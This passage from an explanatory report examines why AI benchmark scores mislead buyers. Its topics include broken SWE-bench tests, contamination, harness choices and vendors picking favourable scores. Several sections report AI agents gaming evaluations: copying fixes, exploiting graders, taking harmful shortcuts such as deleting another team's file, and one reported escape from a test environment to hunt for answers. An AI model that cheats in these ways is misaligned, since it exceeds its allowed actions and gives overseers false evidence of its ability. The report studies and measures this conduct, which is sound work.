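| Tests checked functions that the description did not request | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other material faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| No material fault found | 56 | 40.6% |

A problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how tests can reject a good solution over an unstated detail. A user filed an issue complaining that pylint's diagrams of program structure left out type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, which the issue never mentions. A model that fixes the diagrams perfectly but calls its function `read_type_hint` would fail, because Python stops with an error when the tests try to import `get_annotation`.

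One problem is based on a change that fixed three issues in SymPy, a mathematics library. The problem's description covers only one of those issues, but its tests cover all three.

OpenAI found material faults in 59.4% of the problems it audited, but these were the problems its o3 model failed most often, so the figure does not describe the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, since the audit left out the other 362. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that are too easy to pass, because o3 would usually have passed them and OpenAI would not have selected those problems.

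R&D World (2026) lists a score of 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, though no model could score above 83.6% if all 82 problems were impossible. Even if it solved all the other 418 problems, the model must also have solved about 60 of the 82. Either many of these problems were more solvable than the engineers thought, or the model had information that the descriptions left out.

### What the models already knew

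OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not clearly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 and that "hidden tests will check new behavior". This shows how knowledge of a project's later history can help a model pass, but it does not prove that the model had memorised the benchmark, because a programmer who knew Django well might also have remembered the parameter.

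OpenAI then looked for contamination in its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It gave another model, GPT-5, the description, original fix and tests for each problem, and let it question the three models for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of some original fixes or descriptions word for word. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

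The probe leaves little doubt that the three models had trained on some of this material, but its design makes the extent hard to judge. The questioner had the answers and could have revealed parts of them, although OpenAI used another model to check for this. Some fixes are so short that a good programmer might write nearly the same lines. OpenAI published striking examples without saying what share of the 500 problems each model could recall. A model that recites a fix after persistent prompting may also not use that memory when solving the problem.

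So the probe cannot measure how many points contamination added. OpenAI says it found evidence that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, and concludes that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark, but it gives no figure for the effect. The 31 nearly impossible problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the field's gain in the preceding six months. OpenAI's conclusion is therefore plausible for the most recent gains but not proven, since earlier models may have solved some of the same problems.

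Outside researchers had also found leaks. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% for other files. In another study it cites, 32.67% of successful fixes were for problems whose issue text or comments already contained the solution. A model could copy these solutions without having seen the problem in training.

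### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI advised developers to report scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro instead. The data company Scale AI had built this benchmark with the older one's faults in mind. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe 1,865 problems from 41 projects. They published 731, withheld 276 that came from start-ups' private code, and held back another 858 to check later for overfitting. The original fixes average 107 lines, compared with 33 in the first SWE-bench.

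To discourage contamination, they took the public problems from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes modified versions of the code to share them on the same terms. They expected companies to avoid training on such code for legal reasons. To prevent failures like the one in pylint, they added a list of requirements to each problem and, where necessary, the names of the functions the tests use.

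Without these additions, GPT-5's success rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that fail valid solutions, but some of it probably occurred because a detailed list of requirements also makes a problem easier. Such a list makes the problem less realistic too, since users who report bugs rarely say what the new functions should be called.

Bing Liu, Scale AI's head of research, agreed with OpenAI's criticisms in the February audit and called them "core motivations behind building SWE-Bench Pro" (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*). The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, also moved its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro (CAIS, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*).

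Scores then rose very quickly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, but the two figures were measured under different conditions. Scale's paper gives 23.3% for GPT-5 at medium effort with a spending limit of $2 per problem. In its main results, the best model scored 43.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7%, compared with 17.6% under the $2 limit. The 80.3% is Anthropic's own figure, and Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5's SWE-Bench Pro Score Is Contested* points out that Anthropic used its own harness. The rise from 43.6% to 80.3% is still almost 37 points, but about 20 of the 57 points in OpenAI's comparison came from the low starting figure.

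OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Pro on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public problems). Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

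The earlier faults had returned. In one problem described in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions call for one space but the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. This time the reviewers also found tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all the problems, and the agents in 4.1%.

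Scale AI does not seem to have replied publicly to the July audit. It had already acknowledged in its paper that a correct solution may fail the original tests. The older benchmark's makers still describe Verified on their SWE-bench page as a set for "reliable evaluation".

### When the answer key is wrong

Every test has some errors, but in research they often do little harm because they lower all scores by a similar amount. They do more harm when a buyer uses the test to decide whether to accept a model, because each error then becomes part of the buyer's requirements. A contract that required 95% on SWE-bench Verified would in practice require a model to name a pylint function `get_annotation`, which the buyer has no use for and probably doesn't know is required.

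Suppose a model must score at least 80% to pass, and can solve the 82 faulty problems only if it already knows what the tests check for. One model solves 90% of the 418 sound problems and none of the faulty ones. It gets 376 out of 500, or 75%, and fails. A weaker model solves 80% of the sound problems but has learned the answers to all the faulty ones. It gets 416, or 83%, and passes. A model can meet a requirement above 83.6% only by solving some of the faulty problems, so a higher requirement selects more strongly for knowledge of the test.

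The top score on SWE-bench Pro raises the same suspicion. The engineers found about 180 tasks with flaws that wrongly made them harder to pass, and the agents found about 170, not counting tasks whose tests were too lenient. If nobody could solve the flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 75% to 77%. A score of 80.3% means that the model solved at least 26 of them by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'. It may have inferred the missing details from nearby code, which is a useful skill, remembered the original fix, or found the fix during the test. The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro in mid-June because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

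Fresh problems collected by the same method would come with similarly bad tests, so good models would still score lower than they deserved. But a weak model could not overtake them by having seen the problems in advance.

### Were the gains real?

For most of the benchmark's life, rising scores reflected better models. OpenAI says SWE-bench Verified provided a strong signal after its release, and results on SWE-bench Pro support this. When Scale introduced SWE-bench Pro in September 2025, developers had had no time to work towards it, yet GPT-5 still did much better than the older GPT-4o. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public problems, while GPT-4o solved 4.9% under the same limits. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 had scored over 70% and GPT-4o 33.2%.

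Part of the early progress came from better harnesses, the software around the model. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on a 300-problem version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness. A customer who uses the better harness gets that improvement too, but not all of it is due to the model.

The later gains are harder to interpret. *How good is Mythos?* puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, about three months ahead of the general trend in AI progress on SWE-bench Pro and a month or two ahead on many other good benchmarks. If that is right, any special advantage on SWE-bench Pro was worth one or two months of progress, which is small compared with the gains of the previous two years but enough to change which model leads at a launch.

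Developers have given buyers little help in correcting for this. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 with a score of 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, it said in a footnote that the model's improvement over Opus 4.6 held after removing problems that showed signs of memorisation. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* objects that Anthropic didn't identify those problems or give the adjusted score, and calls the model's lead over GPT-5.5, which scored 58.6%, "NOT real". That claim is too strong, because the lead might survive the correction. The footnote doesn't show whether it would, since it compares only Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6. Ganhotra reports that OpenAI also published GPT-5.5's score with a similar note about memorisation.

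### OpenAI as developer and judge

OpenAI selected the problems for SWE-bench Verified, used the scores to promote its models and assess their risks, and then decided when the benchmark was no longer valid. It did the same with SWE-bench Pro, except that it did not select the problems. At the time of its July audit, OpenAI had reason to want SWE-bench Pro retired, since GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% in R&D World's June figures, behind Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2% and Mythos 5 at 80.3%. Critics quoted in Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) complained that OpenAI had rejected the test just after Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's AI company, overtook GPT-5.5 on it. The audit came out in the same week as OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

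The timing is a reason to check the findings, and some of them hold up well. Anyone can check that the pylint tests import a function not named in the issue. Artificial Analysis, which does not sell a competing model, had dropped SWE-bench Pro three weeks before OpenAI did. But OpenAI also gained from that change. Its coding agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on Artificial Analysis's index when the DeepSWE benchmark replaced SWE-bench Pro, passing Anthropic's agent with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

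OpenAI could have answered much of the suspicion by listing the problems it considered broken, but Ganhotra points out that neither audit included such a list. With one, anyone could recalculate every model's score on the sound problems and see whether Anthropic still led. The choice of problems in the February audit also favoured OpenAI slightly, though probably unintentionally. It covered only problems that OpenAI's own model had trouble with, so it was more likely to find flawed tests that had lowered OpenAI's score than ones that had lowered its competitors' scores.

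Developers still report scores on the benchmark that OpenAI rejected. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), an August report on a new scientific model, includes SWE-bench Pro, though the model's developers altered the test environment so that it could not look up solutions in the project history. Others have turned to their own tests. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE. According to Ganhotra, it gave no results for other companies' models and did not explain how it had vetted the problems. Secret problems are less likely to leak, but outsiders cannot check them for bad tests.

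Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) comes from another company with a product to sell, the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote its grading criteria, which cover the design of the code as well as whether it works. The highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5% in October, down from 54.6% on the previous version. Four models that had scored between 47% and 50% on that version fell by 19 to 26 points. These models may be weaker at the new version's larger problems and higher standards, but the drop would look much the same if their developers had tuned them to the old version.

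## How else can a score rise without better work?

A developer can raise a model's score without training it further, by changing the software that runs it. This happened in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. A model scores higher if it needs fewer moves. People can solve all the games.

### One model, two scores

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly on these games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), this was largely because of the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of the game record once the record grew too long. OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised the old record instead. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced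 a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, now publishes results from both kinds of harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these figures for a later OpenAI model, on games that are not public:

| Harness | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 38.6% | 54.8% | 62.7% |
| Adapted | 98.0% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 98.6% |

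With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted harness uses OpenAI's features for preserving hidden reasoning and condensing long conversations.

A bigger budget does not explain the gap, since the adapted runs in the table cost about $17,000 to $21,000 each and the standard ones about $26,000 to $48,000. Changing the effort setting moved the score by 45 points with the standard harness and by about two points with the adapted one, so the standard harness mostly measured how well the model worked after losing its earlier reasoning.

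### When does a special harness mislead?

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the adapted one to see what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. OpenAI recommends that buyers rely on tests with its own settings, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, use those settings. That is good advice for customers of those products.

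A score obtained with a special harness fairly measures ability if customers can get the same harness at a known price and nobody tailored it to the test. OpenAI's two settings meet both conditions. A harness with hints about the games would fail the second condition. So would one that its builders had adjusted on the same games until the score stopped rising, which would be adaptive overfitting of the harness rather than the model.

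Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead a buyer even when each harness is fair. The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% without mentioning the harness. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building agents, reports that its harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. A buyer who compares OpenAI's 99.9% with the 30.16% sees a gap of 70 points. If the 30.16% comes from the standard harness, the gap is about 33 points when both models use that harness, and it disappears when each uses a special one. However, the Strands figure is a vendor's own, and anyone can practise on ARC-AGI-3's 25 public games, so the result would be more convincing if ARC Prize repeated it on the unpublished games.

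A score can also rise because the model gets several attempts at each task and only one has to succeed. Such a score is reasonable for a programmer whose automatic tests can pick out the working version, but it is the wrong figure for a lawyer who would have to read five draft contracts to find the good one.

Developers can also run several copies of a model as a team. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find hard-to-find facts on the web, Anthropic lists 74.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 working alone and 82.1% for a team of agents. A buyer needs to know which of the two they would be buying.

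### Four coding launches in one week

In the first days of September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models and published scores on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 67.4%. A reader could easily conclude that Meta had the best coding model and Anthropic had fallen well behind.

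Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, shows that this conclusion is unsafe because the four scores did not come from one controlled experiment. Google and Meta ran their own models and took many of their competitors' figures from public leaderboards or the competitors' announcements. OpenAI's table repeats whole rows of numbers from Anthropic's, which Marie takes as strong evidence of copying.

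Some of the announcements gave the same older model very different scores:

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic's figure | Meta's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Marie suspects that the benchmark version, harness, tools, budget or scoring differed. Opus 5 leads in both columns on AutomationBench, but the scores differ enough that a contract requiring 40% would admit both models by Meta's figures and neither by Anthropic's.

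Marie sees nothing improper in quoting a competitor's published score if the source is clear and the conditions match. But unequal effort can make a comparison unfair even when every number is accurate. For example, a company may try many configurations of its new model at the highest reasoning setting, then compare it with a rival's older, lower-effort result.

### Which results appear

A company can also choose which benchmarks to report. If five equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, each will come first on about four by luck. Each developer can then report only those four, so that its model ranks first on every benchmark in the announcement.

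*CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a market for AI code-review tools in which "every vendor that publishes a benchmark wins its own". The choice of measure may be enough to cause this. A tool that makes few comments does well on the share of its comments that programmers act on, while one that comments on everything does well on the share of problems it catches. Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking depends materially on how much weight each measure gets. Two of the group work for Greptile and Augment, which have their own review tools, so their benchmark deserves the same scrutiny as the ones they criticise.

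### Graders and voters

When the grader is another language model, a bad answer may win. Zheng, Pang and colleagues showed this in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), using AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares each answer with one from a reference model. They answered every question with the same unrelated text, which won about 77% of the comparisons, or 86.5% after the benchmark's adjustment for answer length. These figures are for judges used in 2024, but they show that a system can get a high win rate without any ability to answer the questions.

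Human votes can be manipulated too. Using about 1.7 million past votes, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that a few hundred false votes could improve a model's rank. The Arena's rating formula makes this plausible. A model that has won half of 10,000 honest votes against equal opponents needs about 300 false votes in its favour to gain 10 points, and a new model with 1,000 honest votes needs about 30. The experiment does not show that anyone has done this on the live site, and false votes that the site detects and removes would have no effect.

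### Agent benchmarks passed without doing the task

Agents can affect the environment in which a tester scores them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a program that searches a benchmark for ways to score highly without doing the work. On nine of ten popular agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, it reached near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. BenchJack also scored above 90% on OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use. An audit reported a month earlier had reached only 73% on OSWorld, though it reached 100% on six of the eight benchmarks it covered, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026).

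The most common serious faults were failing to separate the agent from the grader and using graders that relied on results the agent could alter. Wang and colleagues then had a second program repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of repair brought that share below 10% on four of the better-designed benchmarks, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after a repair because the weakness was part of their basic design.

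BenchJack was meant to cheat, so its results are weak evidence of how often ordinary agents do. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. They counted a run only if the agent's record, its submission or the grader's output showed that a shortcut or a scoring fault had earned credit. The share of runs counted ranged from 0% to 67%.

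The highest share was on Frontier Science, a set of research problems. Two models passed 494 of 960 attempts (51%), but in 331 of those passes they had taken a shortcut, mostly by finding the paper behind the question and copying its solution. If all 331 had failed without the shortcut, the pass rate would have been 17%. Some would probably have passed anyway, so the pass rate without shortcuts is probably between 17% and 51%.

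The share was also about two-thirds on AutoLab, but no more than 22% on any of the remaining benchmarks. The 22% figure, for SWE-bench Verified, overestimates the share for the whole benchmark because the auditors had picked out suspicious runs beforehand. Five sets of runs were clean, but four of those came from internal test suites, apparently Tencent's, and some of the auditors work at Tencent. The auditors used a language model to classify the runs. In a sample labelled by people, it caught 29 of 38 cases of copying and raised two false alarms, so the counts are more likely too low than too high.

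Shao and colleagues could compare the score with and without the fault in five cases. The scores differed by 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are severe examples, not averages. In one of them, an empty submission received full marks.

A grader can also check the wrong thing. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents work with medical records. When an agent enters an order, the software replies that the order went through, although no record changes, and the grader relies on that reply. The maintainers deliberately left out the step of updating the record and documented this choice, but a hospital would still be wrong to read the score as proof that agents updated records correctly. Unlike the faulty tests in SWE-bench, which mostly failed good work, this kind of fault gives credit for work that wasn't done.

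### Models that look up the answers

An agent searching the web for a BrowseComp answer may find a page that leaks it. Anthropic first reported 86.81% for a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents. A better detection system later flagged 11 answers that the agents had reached in an unintended way. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the agents still solved eight, and the score fell to 86.57%. For Sonnet 4.6, the agents still solved five of 11 flagged problems, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Both corrections are far smaller than the eight points that Sonnet gained from using a team of agents.

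A model with test awareness recognizes that it is taking a test. If it also identifies the benchmark, it can search for the answer key instead of the fact the question asks for. Anthropic's correction notes link to its account of test awareness on BrowseComp.

Looking up answers can raise a score much more. Wang and colleagues cite the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. For about a quarter of its correct answers, the model had copied the official fix from the project's history. If it could not have solved any of those problems itself, its score would have been about 61%.

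### How often do models cheat?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it is a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested for cheating in its hacking exercises sometimes tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates of attempted cheating over 475 runs per model, including 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI reviews the records by hand and believes that no successful cheat has inflated its published results. Asking the models is not enough to identify cheating, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

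*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how cheating affected the scores of 22 models on 23 hacking tasks at the security company Dreadnode. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Earlier audits of Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, had found far less cheating. NIST found it in 0.3% of all logs, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Part of the difference is that the audits counted different things, and they also covered different models. Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions, which threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

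In December 2026, the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which also covers ordinary work. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest and lowest rates, and *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) adds the rates for Claude and Grok.

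| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A buyer cannot subtract these rates from a benchmark score, because Gray Swan counts harmful shortcuts as well as false passes. In Faisal's example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates for the three Google models differ so much that the company's name is a poor guide. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks training methods matter a great deal.

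InternetUA reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into the website Hugging Face to look for answers to a security evaluation.

### Why this differs from gaming by a developer

A developer may train a model on test questions on purpose to raise its score, but an agent may also cheat without anyone intending it to. Developers often train agents by rewarding them for passing automatic checks, which also rewards any shortcut that passes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate do so. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Teams of agents may therefore cheat more often than tests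 of single agents suggest.

An honest developer can unknowingly publish an inflated score. Once the developer finds out, leaving the score uncorrected is a separate choice. It is better to correct it, as Anthropic did when it made small corrections.

Fresh questions are also a weaker defence against altered test results than against memorised answers, because an agent that can alter its results can do so on a question it has never seen. The agent may keep cheating once it is in use. A model that has memorised a benchmark is merely less able than its score indicates, but an agent that cheats to pass a tester's check may cheat to pass an insurer's check on the claims it settles. The insurer would then record a claim as correctly settled even if it was not.

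## Which testing rules keep a score informative when much depends on it?

A rule that stops one way of inflating a score usually doesn't stop others, so a buyer has to combine several rules. Each one costs money, takes time or makes results harder to compare.

### Hidden questions and the people who have seen them

A hidden test set works only if everyone who has seen the questions keeps them out of training. That includes the people who wrote them, the organisation that runs the test and anyone who paid for it. The developer may see them too, because testing a model on the developer's servers means sending the questions there.

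The best-known dispute about such access concerns FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%. According to Fortune (2025), it later emerged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that mathematicians who wrote problems for it had not known this. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them all, and has the solutions to all but 50, for which it receives only the questions. Epoch AI was still finishing the set of 50 when it published these terms, after the o3 announcement.

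OpenAI had promised not to train on the FrontierMath problems, but only in "a verbal agreement", Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, wrote in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Branford and Kraft argue that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise, so the deal is not evidence that o3's score was false. But outsiders could not check this, and a promise not to train on the problems would not stop a developer from using them to choose between versions of a model.

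The 50 problems with withheld solutions are a weak check on this. For a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, the gap between its scores on the other 250 and on these 50 has a standard error of 6.7 points, so an unfair advantage of up to about 13 points could be mistaken for chance variation.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. Only 12 of the remaining 338 are public. Publishing problems lets outsiders check them but doesn't guarantee quality, since SWE-bench Verified kept its bad tests for 18 months while they were public.

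### Practice questions and secret questions from one pool

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark run by MLCommons, an industry association. It measures how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer to prompts about 12 hazards, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Three contractors wrote the prompts, and MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 at random from the same pool. Developers can practise on one set, a tenth of which is public, and MLCommons keeps the other secret for grading.

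Because the split is random, the two sets are equally hard on average. With the rebuilt ImageNet test, by contrast, nobody could be sure that the new images were as hard as the old ones. A model that does better on the practice prompts has therefore probably been fitted to them. If a model gives unacceptable answers to about 2% of prompts, sets of this size can detect a gap of about 0.4 points. MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve to rotate into the secret set and to watch for overfitting.

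However, the contractors could write several variants of one prompt, and a random split can put some in each set. Training a model on the practice prompts may then improve its answers to their secret variants too, and the two scores will still agree. Keeping all variants of a prompt in the same set would prevent this.

MLCommons also keeps its grader, a group of language models, secret. A developer with a copy could use it to block every answer that it would reject. The chatbot would then score perfectly but still give the kinds of harmful answers that the grader misses. The secrecy also means that outsiders cannot examine the grader, which Ghosh and colleagues believe is the largest source of error in the scores. They warn that a result's error range can span more than one of the five grades, which run from Poor to Excellent. A buyer who insists on "Good" may therefore reject a chatbot because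 of the grader's mistakes.

Ghosh and colleagues also require the advertised system to have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the tested one. Violations can lead to a permanent ban. The Arena adopted a similar requirement after the Maverick episode. The rule takes little effort and closes an obvious loophole, but Ghosh and colleagues were introducing a new benchmark and had no enforcement record to report.

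### Saturation is a different problem from overfitting

One large study appears to show that hiding questions does little good. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, recorded 14 properties of 60 language benchmarks and looked for those that go with saturation. They measure saturation with the index

*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

Here *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the standard error of the difference. If the two scores are almost equal, *S* is close to 1. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

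Benchmarks with hidden test data were about as saturated as public ones. Benchmarks put together by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. A benchmark's age and the size of its test set were the strongest predictors of saturation.

The result on secrecy rests on only four hidden test sets. If two of the four were saturated, the true saturation rate for such benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The result on expert curation is also tentative, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge, because the benchmarks differ in age as well as in who made them. The effect of size follows partly from the formula, since more questions mean a smaller SE and a lower *S*.

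The count of 29 depends heavily on how they calculated the standard error. They treated a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. If the best model scores 92% on 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 90%, their index is 0.93, which is very high. The usual standard error would give 0.09, which is low. When they tried the usual formula, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the index's five bands, although their order changed little.

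A hidden test set can prevent leaked answers from distorting scores, but it cannot prevent saturation, because secrecy does not stop models from improving. If five models can each do 98% of an insurer's work, they will all score about 98% on a fresh sample. Those scores are right, but the test is saturated. If five equally able models score between 60% and 84% on a leaked test because their developers memorised different numbers of answers, the ranking is worthless even though the test is not saturated.

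Saturation, when all the candidates score near the maximum, is a problem for a buyer who wants the best model. Harder questions, or more of them, can help tell the candidates apart. For a buyer who only needs a model that meets a standard, it is a good result if all the candidates meet it.

### Telling developers less about their scores

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to reduce what each submission reveals about the hidden questions:

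1. The organiser chooses a step size, say 2 points.
2. The organiser scores each submission on the hidden questions.
3. If the score beats the developer's last published score by more than the step, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step.
4. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the last published score.

Suppose a developer submits six versions of a model:

| Version | Actual score | Score it must beat | Published score |
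|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4% | None | 70% |
| 2 | 71.3% | 72% | 70% |
| 3 | 69.0% | 72% | 70% |
| 4 | 72.6% | 72% | 72% |
| 5 | 73.5% | 74% | 72% |
| 6 | 74.7% | 74% | 74% |

The developer cannot tell that version 2 did better than version 3. The majority-vote attack needs this kind of information, but under the Ladder an attacker learns something only when an answer sheet sets a new record. Among 1,000 coin-toss answer sheets, about seven set a record on average, even if any improvement counts, so the attacker can take a vote among about seven useful sheets instead of 500.

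Blum and Hardt prove that, with *k* submissions and *n* questions, the error grows no faster than the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*, compared with the square root of *k*/*n* for an ordinary leaderboard under attack. This is a great improvement for large *k*, but the guarantee is still loose. For 100 submissions and 1,000 questions, it places the published score within about 33 points of the best version's true score, with 95% confidence, and that margin is too wide for any buyer to use.

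The Ladder does much better in practice. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its step automatically, publishing a new score only when it beats the previous best by more than one standard error. This version withstood a simulated attack, and the top ten barely changed when they applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition. That competition had little overfitting, so the second test shows that the Ladder does little harm but doesn't show that it reduces overfitting in a real competition.

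A developer can weaken the protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An organiser would have to count submissions from subsidiaries and partners together. The protection also has disadvantages for honest developers, who get no credit for small improvements and cannot tell which changes helped. Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting on large test sets, so these disadvantages are most worth accepting when the hidden set is small and a pass mark depends on it.

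### Replacing the questions

Replacing questions reduces the advantage a model gets from leaked answers. In the earlier example of a model that had memorised 300 of 500 answers, replacing half the questions at random would cut its false gain from 24 points to 12. The rule therefore needs to specify how many questions to replace. China requires monthly updates to question banks but doesn't specify how many questions must change.

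Renewing the questions makes scores harder to compare over time, because a score may change only because the new questions are easier or harder. Testers can correct for this by running an old model on the new questions. Suppose last year's model scored 84% on last year's questions and scores 80% on this year's, while a new model scores 86% on this year's. The improvement is six points, not the two points found by comparing 86% with 84%. This method works only if the old model is still available, and companies often withdraw old models from their online services.

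CodeReviewBench uses both a live test and a fixed one. Every day, its software collects recent comments that AI tools have made on programmers' code and checks whether the programmers acted on them. The fixed test is a set of 50 code changes in which experts have marked 136 problems. The live test can reveal that a tool has changed, and the fixed test can then confirm this under equal conditions. Zhang and colleagues had fixed-test results from before and after five shifts in the tools' performance. The two tests agreed on the direction of all five shifts, and on the size of four of them to within three points.

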